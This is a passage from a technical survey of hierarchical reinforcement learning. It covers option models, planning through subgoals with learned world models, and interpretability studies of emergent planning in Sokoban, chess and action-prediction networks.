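Even with separate models, an agent has to decide how much each should predict. A model trained to predict the next camera image would have to reproduce the corridor's wallpaper, which has no effect on reward. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited capacity should model only what its planning will use. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same updates:

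E_model[R + γv(S′)] = E_environment[R + γv(S′)]

This must hold from every state, for every policy and every value function v in the set. The predicted state doesn't have to exist. Suppose the corridor's door jams half the time even with the key, so pushing it leaves the agent either at +3, worth 1, or at +2, worth 0.82. For this value function, a value-equivalent model could predict a single invented state worth 0.91.

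An expectation model with correct averages fits this definition because it is value equivalent for every value function that is linear in the features. Adding functions and policies to the set makes the requirement stricter, and if the set includes all possible ones, only an exact model satisfies it.

Grimm argues that this principle underlies the success of several earlier systems, including MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. The idea has roots in value-aware model learning, which *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) dates to 2017. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the same advantage over traditional methods, which ignore a model's purpose and can waste capacity on irrelevant aspects of the environment.

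Leaving out details that don't affect value becomes a problem when the reward changes. Suppose the door is always unlocked, so having the key makes no difference to value. A value-equivalent model can then leave the key out. If the designer later rewards the agent only for bringing the key to the goal, the model can't represent the difference between success and failure, and the agent has to learn about the key from scratch. An option model that predicts features would still give "has the key" a weight of 0.656 after "fetch the key". The agent would have to relearn its values and the reward part of the model, but not where the skill leads.

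One way to prepare for such changes is to include value functions for other goals the agent might get. The model then has to keep whatever matters for any of them, which makes it larger but more reusable.

### Learning options and an abstract model together

Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, built an agent whose model predicts only goals. AgentOWL gets a list of goals, each a yes-or-no test such as "the player is touching the key", and learns an option for each. Its abstract state is the list of answers:

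f(s) = (g₁(s), g₂(s), g₃(s), …)

For each option, the model takes the full current state as input and predicts which goals will hold when the option stops. It consists of short programs that a language model writes, each proposing a simple rule about one goal. AgentOWL multiplies the programs' predictions, after raising each to a power θᵢ that reflects how much to trust it:

p(f′ⱼ | s) ∝ Π pᵢ(f′ⱼ | s)^θᵢ

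It needs little data because it only has to fit the powers. It also initially treats each option as changing only its own goal. In the corridor, until the data showed otherwise, it would predict that "fetch the key" doesn't unlock the door.

To plan two options in a row, the agent needs a full state from which to start the second, but the model predicts only an abstract state. AgentOWL therefore stores one real example of each abstract state and plans the second option from that example. This approximation can fail if two full states satisfy the same goals but differ in another way that matters.

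AgentOWL uses the model to guide its practice. It trains a policy inside the model, where an episode lasts at most four options, and at first follows this policy in the real game. It also trains a second policy on real experience and gradually switches to it, so errors in the model don't limit its final performance. If none of AgentOWL's well-trained options reliably reaches a new goal, a language model picks a goal that AgentOWL can already reach as a stepping stone. In the corridor, the stepping stone to "past the door" might be "has the key". AgentOWL then adds a new option that starts from the stepping stone, and a provisional model of that option.

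When the paper appeared in February 2026, it covered selected rooms from *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, where the goals were to touch particular objects. A later version adds a simulated robot arm with 15 goals for lifting and stacking blocks. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared AgentOWL with three agents based on Rainbow. One learned a separate policy for each goal, one used a single goal-conditioned network, and one could use earlier options but had no world model. They counted an option as mastered when it succeeded in more than half of its last 100 attempts. These are the averages for *Montezuma's Revenge* over three runs of 5 million steps:

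| Agent | Options mastered, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Separate policies | 13.0 |
| Goal-conditioned network | 13.0 |
| Options without a world model | 13.0 |
| AgentOWL, goals in random order | 16.7 |
| AgentOWL, goals ordered by a language model | 16.3 |
| AgentOWL, goals ordered by hand | 18.0 |

AgentOWL reached all 18 within the first million steps. In the other tasks, it also mastered the most options for most of training, although agents without a hierarchy were sometimes ahead early on. The hard goals needed sequences of actions that the other agents never found.

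To test what the model contributes, Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran another experiment in which they kept AgentOWL's trained model of *Montezuma's Revenge* but reset all the agent's options, then rewarded the agent only for touching the key. Many of the options along the route to the key improved, while those for irrelevant goals stayed poor, because the model had directed practice towards the skills needed to reach the key.

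AgentOWL could also combine its skills in new situations. When it began *Private Eye* from an unfamiliar place, its success rates on three goals it had already mastered were 2%, 1% and 26%. After it learned one more option, which returned it to the usual starting place, it reached all three every time without further training. In a block-stacking test, it succeeded in all 100 attempts on a layout it had not trained on, compared with 73% for an ordinary deep Q-network. The test used only one new layout, so it is weak evidence of how AgentOWL would handle larger changes.

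Much of AgentOWL's advantage may come from the language models, which the other agents didn't have. Without the stepping stones these models suggested, AgentOWL mastered fewer options or needed more experience. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked as well as the larger Gemini models in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the method doesn't need a powerful one. But even a small model's training data may include text about such a well-known game.

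AgentOWL also relies on software that lists the objects on the screen. The amount of computation AgentOWL needs grows with the number of goals, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues assume is below 100. For the Atari games, they chose the rooms and used every object in them as a goal, so AgentOWL never had to decide which goals were worth modeling.

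## Planning through subgoals and discarding the useless ones

Once the corridor agent has a model of each skill, it can compare plans without carrying them out. The standard method is value iteration. For each state, the planner looks at every option the agent could start there and sets the state's value to the best result on offer:

V(s) ← max [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

The maximum is over the options o, including single steps, and the sum is over the states s′ where the option might stop. The two parts of the option model are r and p.

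Suppose the agent has the options "fetch the key", "go to the door" and "go to the goal", and can start the last one only at or beyond the door, with the key in hand. All values begin at zero. In each sweep, the planner updates every state using only the values from the previous sweep. In the first sweep, "go to the goal" gives the state at the door with the key its value of 0.90. In the second, "go to the door" carries value back six steps to the key's cell, and in the third, "fetch the key" carries it back to the start. If the planner used only single steps, value would move back one step per sweep.

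| State | Value | Sweeps with single steps | Sweeps with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, with the key | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| −4, key just taken | 0.48 | 8 | 2 |
| 0, no key (start) | 0.31 | 12 | 3 |
| Door, no key | 0.25 | 14 | 3 |

Adding options reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of sweeps. Computation can be counted in look-aheads, each of which is the calculation for one step or option in one state. The corridor has 14 states in which the agent must choose, so twelve sweeps with two single steps per state take 336 look-aheads, while three sweeps with two steps and three options take up to 210. The order of updates also matters, since a planner that worked backwards from the goal and used each new value immediately would need only one sweep of single steps, but it would have to know where to begin.

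Sutton and colleagues call an option useful if its model supplies the maximum in at least one state. In the third sweep, "fetch the key" is worth 0.31 at the start, while a single step left is worth nothing because the next cell's value is still zero. An option that presses the lamp's switch takes a step and brings the agent no closer to the goal, so it never supplies the maximum. This test has to take place during planning, because once all the values are correct, a step left from the start is also worth 0.31 and "fetch the key" only ties with it.

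### Which options speed up planning

Extra options can make planning slower. In their two-room grid with the penalty field, Sutton and colleagues found that planning with the shortest-path option added was worse than planning with single steps alone. Each state needed five look-ahead calculations instead of four, and a route through the penalties was rarely part of a good plan.

They then compared four kinds of option in a larger grid with four rooms, a penalty region and moves that went in the intended direction only two times out of three. The reward-respecting options and the shortest-path options both led to the four hallways. The eigenoptions followed the four slowest-varying features of the grid's layout, and option-critic learned its options from the task reward. Sutton and colleagues learned models in the same way and ran the same planner for every kind.

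Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by the shortest-path options, the eigenoptions and the option-critic options. Planning with single steps alone started more slowly than with the eigenoptions but later overtook it, and ended with a slightly higher estimated value for the start than any set of options. This final lead may mean little, because several methods' estimates exceeded the highest value any policy could achieve. They were probably too high because a planner that always takes the largest of several noisy estimates tends to pick an overestimate.

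Option-critic finished last, which is surprising because its options also pursue the task reward. Its agent learned to reach the goal reliably, but it learned only from states it visited, and in much of the grid its options behaved almost at random. The planner updated states from the whole grid, including those where the options were poor. An agent that chose more carefully which states to update might benefit more from the same options.

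The comparison supports reward-respecting subtasks over shortest-path options, since both kinds of option had the same hallways as subgoals. It is weaker evidence against eigenoptions and option-critic, which found their own subgoals, whereas the researchers picked the hallways by hand.

### Planning among subgoals only

The planner can save more work by leaving out most of the states. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that plans over a short list of subgoals. A local model takes a state s and a nearby subgoal g, and predicts r(s, g), the discounted reward on the way to g, and Γ(s, g), the probability of reaching g, discounted by the time it takes. Because the model never predicts a whole state, it avoids the impossible states that one-step models often produce when an agent chains many predictions.

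Planning first finds the value of each subgoal from its neighbours, then gives every other state a value through a subgoal within reach:

u(g) = max [r(g, g′) + Γ(g, g′) u(g′)]

v(s) = max [r(s, g) + Γ(s, g) u(g)]

In the corridor, the subgoals could be "key just taken", "at the door with the key", "at the door without the key" and "at the goal". Being at the door with the key is worth 0.90. The key's cell is six steps from the door, so Γ is 0.53 and having just taken the key is worth 0.48. Γ from the start to the key is 0.66, so the start is worth 0.31, as before. If someone later unlocks the door for good, only the local model of reaching the goal without the key needs to change. Being at the door without the key is then also worth 0.90, and the start, two steps away, is worth 0.73.

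An agent that acted only on these values could just move from subgoal to subgoal. If a subgoal lay in a side passage, the agent might go through that passage every time. Lo and colleagues avoid this by using v as the potential in potential-based shaping, while an ordinary learner keeps estimating the value of single steps. The plan guides learning without changing which policy is best.

They tested this in another grid of four rooms, with the hallways and the goal as subgoals. The agent learned with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. After one successful episode, plain one-step Sarsa had updated only the action just before the reward. With goal-space planning, every action the agent had tried received feedback, positive or negative. Over 100 runs, a version of Sarsa that spreads each error over earlier steps reached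 the best policy much sooner with planning than without it. But the agent had its subgoal models from the start, so this comparison doesn't count the experience needed to learn them.

Goal-space planning also sped up Double DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network. In PinBall, one of the test environments, the agent steers a ball between obstacles. The state includes the ball's position and velocity, but a subgoal specified only the position, so the agent could reach it at any speed. Lo and colleagues report that the method tolerates fairly large errors in its models and somewhat poor subgoals, but that very poor subgoals can make learning worse than without planning.

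This can happen in the corridor. Suppose the list contains the door's cell and the goal but not the key, and the door's value is averaged over visits with and without the key. The potential then rises towards the locked door, so an agent without the key loses a little shaping reward with every correct step to the left and takes longer to find the best policy. Lo and colleagues supplied the subgoals themselves and left the problem of discovering them to other work.

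### Hierarchical world models

Several systems from 2026 plan through subgoals that nobody listed in advance. They use world models, networks that predict how an environment will change in response to actions. Instead of a reward, the agent gets a picture of the situation it should bring about. A network turns this picture and a picture of the current situation into lists of numbers, called latent states. The planner then searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal.

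In the corridor, a planner that looked only four steps ahead would go to the locked door and stay there, because no other state within reach is closer to the goal. To succeed, it has to consider plans that first move away from the goal. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does this with a system called HWM, which has two models. The high-level model predicts the result of a macro-action, a short code that stands for a whole sequence of actions. With z for the current latent state and z* for the goal, the planner chooses macro-actions m₁ to m_H that minimise

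‖z* − F_high(z, m₁, …, m_H)‖

The state predicted after m₁ becomes the subgoal. A second search then uses the low-level model to find single actions that lead to it. The agent carries out a few of these actions, observes the result and plans again. With three macro-actions of four steps each, the corridor planner could find that the route to the goal begins with the key.

The researchers tested HWM on a real robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it elsewhere, given only one picture of the desired result. The hand must first move to the object, which may take the hand further from its final position. HWM succeeded in 70% of 50 trials with a cup and 60% of 50 with a box. A flat planner, which lacks the upper level but uses the same low-level model, never succeeded. On drawers, the flat planner succeeded 30% of the time and HWM 70%.

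The benefit grew with distance. In Push-T, a simulated task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position, the flat planner succeeded 84% of the time and HWM 89% when the goal was 25 steps away. At 75 steps, the rates were 17% and 61%. One reason is that the high-level model needs fewer predictions. On robot videos, it was less accurate than the low-level model up to one second ahead but more accurate beyond about a second and a half.

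HWM trains on segments cut at random or regular intervals, so its subgoals are points along a predicted route. Nothing marks the state with the key as more important than the state before it. The subgoals are also complete latent states, including details that don't matter for the task.

In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), each level learns its own latent states. Higher levels predict further ahead, and training pushes them to drop whatever they can't predict that far ahead. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail about its legs, which move back and forth too quickly to predict. A subgoal at these levels therefore specifies the robot's rough position but not its pose. A feature that rarely changes, like "has the key", should also survive.

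With three levels, H-JEPA succeeded 73% of the time in this maze, compared with 18% for a flat planner. A three-level version of HWM, built on the same code and data, did only about half as well as H-JEPA, so the separate latent states made a large difference here. But success stayed at 21–22% when Zhang and colleagues searched over single actions and used the three-level model's higher levels only to judge the outcome, so the separate states weren't sufficient on their own.

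Adding levels did not always help. A fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%. In Push-T, two levels matched or beat the flat planner, but three did badly, probably because many recorded episodes were too short to train the third level. The higher levels also dropped little detail in the tasks with blocks and cubes, where fast and slow changes are less distinct.

### Subgoals that only look reachable

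A planner searches for the best predicted result, so it also finds plans whose value its model overestimates. Suppose it compares 100 worthless plans, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest estimate will be about 0.38 on average, which is more than the 0.31 that fetching the key is really worth, and it will tend to rise as the planner compares more plans.

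Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, observed the problem in a planner similar to HWM. They added an upper level to LeWorldModel, a small flat world model, without retraining the original. In Push-T, the hierarchy did worse than the flat planner at every distance. At 25 steps, where there was little to gain, the flat planner succeeded 94.0% of the time and the hierarchy 89.3%.

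To find the cause, they replaced the planned subgoals with real states from recorded runs. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%, so the lower level could follow good subgoals and the upper level was choosing bad ones. They then compared the upper level's predictions with the recorded states. For macro-actions taken from the recordings, the error was 0.081 at the first subgoal and 0.216 at the second. For those chosen by the search, it was 0.347 at the first and 0.011 at the second. The search had found plans that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through a poor intermediate state, which the lower level had to reach.

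The researchers then restricted the search to macro-actions close to those in the training data. They also tested a version that planned its subgoals once, at the beginning, and worked through them in order:

| Planner | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 75 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Hierarchy, free search | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Hierarchy, restricted search | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Restricted search, subgoals planned once | 64.0% | 22.0% |

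The restriction helped at both distances, but at 50 steps the hierarchy beat the flat planner only when it also kept to its first plan. At 75 steps, keeping to the first plan hurt performance because the agent could not correct wrong subgoals. Caselli and colleagues used a small model and note that HWM did much better with a larger one, so their result is a reason for caution about adding a planner to an existing model, not an argument against hierarchy.

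A planner can also avoid proposing most bad subgoals in the first place. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model to turn random noise into states the agent could reach within a fixed number of steps. The planner searches over the noise, so nearly everything it considers is a plausible next subgoal. Extreme noise can still produce impossible states, so the planner penalizes it. In Push-T with random starts and goals, and with positions given directly instead of images, this planner succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 20% for HWM and 21% for a flat planner. Generating subgoals this way makes planning slower.

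With images and a goal 75 steps away, the new planner succeeded 50% of the time and HWM 14%. But HWM's own study had reported 61% at that distance. The two studies may have used different settings, so the size of the new planner's lead over HWM is uncertain. The more reliable comparison is with the flat model that serves as the new planner's lower level, which never succeeded at 75 steps in the same test.

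Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, do without the high-level search. They leave HWM's two models unchanged and train a small network to supply the input that a macro-action would otherwise provide. Its training rewards predictions that stay close to recorded states and end near the goal, so it learns from routes that an agent really took. These are success rates on four sets of 50 simulated tasks, averaged over three versions of the underlying model:

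| Task | HWM with search | HWM with learned subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube | 51.3% | 70.4% |
| Push-T | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Four rooms | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 35.3% | 71.1% |

Since the world model is the same in both columns, the gains come from choosing better subgoals. The agent also ran between 1.3 and 4.4 times as fast overall. Using evenly spaced points between the current latent state and the goal as subgoals gave a success rate of at most 4.7%, since a straight line between two latent states may run through a wall.

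### The cost of finishing an option

A good plan can become outdated while the agent carries it out. Suppose the corridor agent is at −1 on its way to the key when it sees the caretaker unlock the door. If it finishes "fetch the key" first, it needs another 11 steps to reach the goal, and its return from that moment is 0.35. If it turns round immediately, it needs five steps and the return is 0.66.

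Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the cost of such commitment into two parts. The first is the loss from finishing an option when another has become better. The second is a loss from training. An agent that learns while finishing every option judges each one as if it could never stop early. It may then avoid a risky shortcut that would be worth trying if it could turn back. Liu and Jing calculated both losses in a small gridworld where each step costs one point:

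| What the agent learned to do | Return if it finishes each option | Return if it chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each option | −12 | −11 |
| Choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the first agent reconsider saves one step on average, and training it to do so saves three more. The worst result comes from an agent that learned to rely on reconsidering but is then prevented from doing it.

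Liu and Jing prove that reconsidering the current option at every step is at least as good as finishing it when there are two levels and the policy that chooses options is optimal for the way it was trained. They give a counterexample for more than two levels. Lower levels may pursue their own rewards, and a new choice from a higher level can then interrupt useful behavior.

They also trained option-critic agents in a four-room grid with random disturbances. With eight options and a one-in-three chance of slipping into a random neighbouring cell, agents that finished each option before choosing another took an average of 28.9 steps to reach the goal. The same agents took 23.4 steps when they could choose again at every step, and agents trained to do this took 16.8. The averages were in the same order in all twelve settings, although some differences were smaller than the variation between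 runs. Gains on simulated robots were mostly small.

Committing to an option still helped during training. Agents that chose again at every step from the beginning explored less effectively and learned worse. In Liu and Jing's best method, the agent therefore finishes its options while collecting experience, but learns the values that apply when it is free to switch. This agrees with Nachum and colleagues' finding that much of the benefit of hierarchy comes from exploration. Once an agent has learned the task, it can keep this benefit without finishing every option.

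### Keeping the options that planning uses

An agent that discovers its own subgoals will also accumulate useless ones. Suppose the corridor agent has learned an option for each of the 50 coloured stones in the earlier example. It then has up to 55 choices in each state, so three sweeps over the original 14 states take up to 2,310 look-aheads, about seven times as many as planning with single steps alone.

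The planner could decide what to discard by counting how often each option supplies the maximum. The options for the stones would score zero. But so would "fetch the key" while the door stayed unlocked, and an agent that discarded it would have to learn it again when the caretaker locked the door. An option's score therefore has to cover a period long enough to include the times when its feature matters.

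Sutton and colleagues propose making such judgements part of a larger loop called the Oak architecture, short for "Options and Knowledge" (written "OaK" in Sutton's 2025 version). The agent constructs and ranks features, then turns the highest-ranked ones into subtasks. It learns an option and a model for each subtask, and plans with the models. It uses the results of planning to decide which features, options and models to keep, and builds new features to replace the others.

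Researchers have demonstrated most of these steps separately, but none of the systems described here runs the whole loop. Sutton and colleagues went from subtasks to options, models and planning, but they did so one stage at a time, with features they had chosen themselves. Wayfarer learns features and options at the same time and uses task reward to choose among the options, but it doesn't plan with a model. AgentOWL learns options together with a model, but its designers supply the goals.

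Sutton and colleagues leave several parts to future work. They expect that running all the steps at once will be straightforward in principle but will raise new problems. They did not test features that many states share or features learned by a deep network. Choosing which states to update during planning, known as search control, is an open problem. This also delays the feedback step, which would judge models and features by how much they improve planning, because Sutton and colleagues expect to measure that improvement with search-control methods that don't exist yet.

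They also suggest that an agent could use planning to compute its models as well as its values. The corridor agent could work out the model of "fetch the key" by chaining four one-step predictions, which gives the weight of 0.66 without another trip. Multiplying this by the 0.53 for "go to the door" gives 0.35, the weight for doing both in a row. The agent could then treat the two as one longer option and, before practicing it, test whether planning with it is faster.

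Ranking features before posing subtasks is harder, because the agent can measure a feature's usefulness in planning only after it has learned an option and a model for it. With 50 stones and one key, it would have to learn 51 skills to discover that it needs only the one for the key. The agent could guess earlier, but less reliably, from the weights of the value function. Once it had reached the goal a few times, the key would have a higher weight than the stones, but the lamp's weight would be as high as the key's until the agent tried the switch.

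## Subgoals that networks form without being told to

Unlike the planners in the previous section, an ordinary deep network has no built-in model or procedure for searching through one. It turns observations into actions, and training adjusts its weights until the actions earn more reward or match recorded behaviour more closely. Such a network might still learn to represent the key as the next thing to get and choose its steps accordingly. Since nobody labelled the subgoal, researchers have to look for it in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce.

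### Reading a plan and rewriting it

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. Most probes are linear. For activations g, a linear probe gives each possible answer k the score

lₖ = wₖ · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. To look for a plan, researchers record an agent's activations, note what the agent does later, and train a probe to predict the later behaviour from the earlier activations.

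A successful probe is weak evidence of a plan by itself. An agent that follows the best route in the corridor heads for the key whenever it doesn't have it, so a probe could predict "will fetch the key next" perfectly from a unit that shows whether the agent has the key now, even if the network contains no plan. A large probe might also compute the plan itself. A useful check is to train the same probe on the raw observation. If it predicts just as well, the activations add nothing. Even if they add information, the network may not use it to choose its actions.

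An intervention tests whether it does. Researchers change the activations to

g′ = g + wₖ

which raises the probe's score for answer k by ‖wₖ‖², then check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Any large disturbance can change behaviour, so they compare the result with the effect of random vectors of similar size. They also need to let the altered run continue. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents interact, one altered action changes the history behind every later decision, so a test of a single output can miss most of the effect.

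### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that plays Sokoban well after training on reward alone, without a model of the game. The version in these studies has three layers and runs them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries them over to the next tick.

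In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe saw only one layer's 32 numbers for its square, so it could do little planning of its own. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw observation. Across the board, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

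For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They wrote "never" onto the squares of the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one, and counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

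| Layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The representations clearly affect what the agent does, though these levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a stricter test on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they added just enough of the probe's vector p to raise its score to a chosen level α:

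h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

The table below gives their main results, for four of the seven kinds of probe they trained. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses. The last column counts an intervention as successful if it worked for any of the alternatives tried:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Interventions that worked, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
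| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was right fairly often, but changing its answer rarely changed the agent's behaviour, so accurate prediction isn't enough to show that the agent uses the information. Of the four, "fill this target next" is the closest to what a person would call a subgoal, but it had the least effect. The network seems to plan routes for the boxes rather than an ordered list of targets. Each position on a route is still a condition that the agent has to bring about on the way to reward.

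Many of the failed interventions would have made the network push a box somewhere it could no longer reach a target. The network may have detected the problem and kept to its original plan. Another possible explanation is that Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations for only one square at a time, so the activations for the other squares may have outweighed the change.

### Extra thinking time

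If the network builds its plan gradually, more computation before the first move should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. Over these ticks, the routes in its activations became better predictions of its later moves. Among 50 versions of the network from early in training, those with more accurate routes gained more from the extra time.

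Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 helped slightly less. The extra time helped the agent avoid greedy moves. Putting a box on a target earns 1 point immediately, but finishing the level earns 10, and a box placed too soon can block the others. On levels that the agent solved only with six extra steps, it placed the first box about four steps too early without them.

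The agent also learned to give itself more time to compute. It sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, despite a penalty of 0.1 points per step. Its plan improved faster during these loops than at other times. Giving it six extra steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers retrained the network with a waiting action that had a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced much of the walking with waiting. Time to compute earns no reward, but the agent can obtain it and it raises the expected return, so it comes close to the opening section's definition of an instrumental goal.

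A network that can continue planning from one step to the next may also need fewer layers. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), Sokoban agents with memory did best with two to four layers, while agents without memory benefited from more. The shallower of two agents with memory had less of its plan ready at first but caught up over the next few moves.

### How the network builds a route

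The same group later worked out much of the method by which the network plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the network's channels directly instead of training probes. A channel is one of the 32 numbers a layer stores for each square, taken over the whole board. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 represented routes. A high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The network builds a route in four steps, which overlap in time:

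1. Weights that respond to the image of the board activate route channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend these routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a route also carry these values back along it and erase dead ends.
4. If several directions compete on one square, the strongest suppresses the others.

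To test the role of these channels, the researchers erased the information stored in them from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 route channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

Changing the box channels directly redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best case for the earlier probe. Changing the channels for the agent's own route worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

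Training on reward alone produced part of a model, since the network's weights encode where each push moves a box. The researchers found similar weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points, though all five shared an architecture and played the same game. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Its route values resemble estimates of reward but leave out the penalty for each step. The network still usually chooses the shorter route, because that route reaches the box first. This difference from the task reward is harmless, but the next section covers learned means that persist as ends, some of them harmful.

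### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose network normally guides a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the move-proposing network without that search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. Changing the activations on squares that future moves would use had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. They also found components that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, which a plan needs for a later move to affect the first.

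They selected puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their study shows that the network can look ahead but not how often it does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though how much it did so varied greatly with the position.

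### Subgoals in a network trained to predict actions

A network can also learn from recordings of other agents by predicting their next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Inferring where the recorded agent is going helps the network predict well. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a network represents the recorded agents' subgoals, and whether a second network can learn to use them.

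The experiments used two environments in which an agent has to visit coloured cells in a set order. The first is a 7 × 7 grid with eight colours, where each subgoal is a pair of colours visited one after the other. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot has to control its eight joints to walk between four colours. Visiting the wrong colour ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only for completing the whole sequence.

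The recordings showed expert agents doing shorter tasks and contained no rewards or subgoal labels. In the grid, each recording covered three subgoals, while the test task required six. None of the five transitions between subgoals in the test appeared in the recordings, so the network couldn't solve the task by repeating a familiar sequence.

Kobayashi and colleagues first trained a base network to predict actions and observations. In the grid, linear probes identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy from the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards, compared with 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Perfect accuracy isn't possible early in a route, because the same first steps can lead to several colours, but the probes became more confident as the agent continued.

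The researchers then steered the network by changing the activations e in a middle layer:

e ← e + Ue

A separate matrix U was trained for each subgoal, using subgoal labels and leaving the base network unchanged. Switching these matrices on in the right order solved new tasks with a high success rate.

A second network, the metacontroller, learned to produce these matrices without labels. During training, it reads a whole recording, including the future, and proposes a code z̃ₜ at every step. A switch βₜ between 0 and 1 determines how far the new code replaces the old one:

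zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

A decoder then turns zₜ into the matrix U. The metacontroller learns to improve the base network's predictions of the recorded actions, with a penalty on the amount of information in its codes. The penalty favors a code like "go to blue", which improves many predictions with little information, over one that specifies every action separately. After training, the switch stayed near 0 most of the time and rose to about 1 when the recorded agent changed subgoals.

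The codes also had some effect in new situations. In the robot task, inserting a colour's code at step 30 raised the rate at which the robot reached that colour from 23% to 36%. For a transition absent from the recordings, a code raised the rate from 10% to 24%. The gains are modest, but the researchers had collected the codes from random runs in other layouts.

The base network had to stay fixed while the metacontroller learned. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start of a recording. This resembles the collapse in option-critic, where one option learns the whole route.

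### Reinforcement learning over internal codes

To solve the test tasks, Kobayashi and colleagues used a method they call internal RL, which replaces the part of the metacontroller that uses future information with a policy that uses only past information. The policy picks a code, which stays in effect until the switch brings in a new one, and the base network chooses the individual actions. Each code therefore works like an option with a learned stopping rule. Only the new policy learns from the task reward. Internal RL resembles manager-worker training, except that the worker is a fixed network that never received a reward.

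If each code reliably led to one of the four subgoals in the grid and the policy picked codes at random, it would choose all six subgoals correctly once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. The base network, choosing one action at a time, succeeds about once in a million attempts because it mostly repeats sequences from the recordings.

The researchers compared internal RL with four other methods in both environments, with 30 runs for each:

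| Method | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| Internal RL | High success rate |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the base network's actions | Failed to learn |
| Internal RL with a new code at every step | Succeeded more often at first but failed to improve |
| Internal RL after training both networks together | Stayed near zero |
| CompILE, an earlier way to learn skills from recordings | Stayed near zero |

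None of the other four learned the tasks within a million episodes. Even the experts completed the robot's test task only 70% of the time, and the published learning curves measure success relative to that rate.

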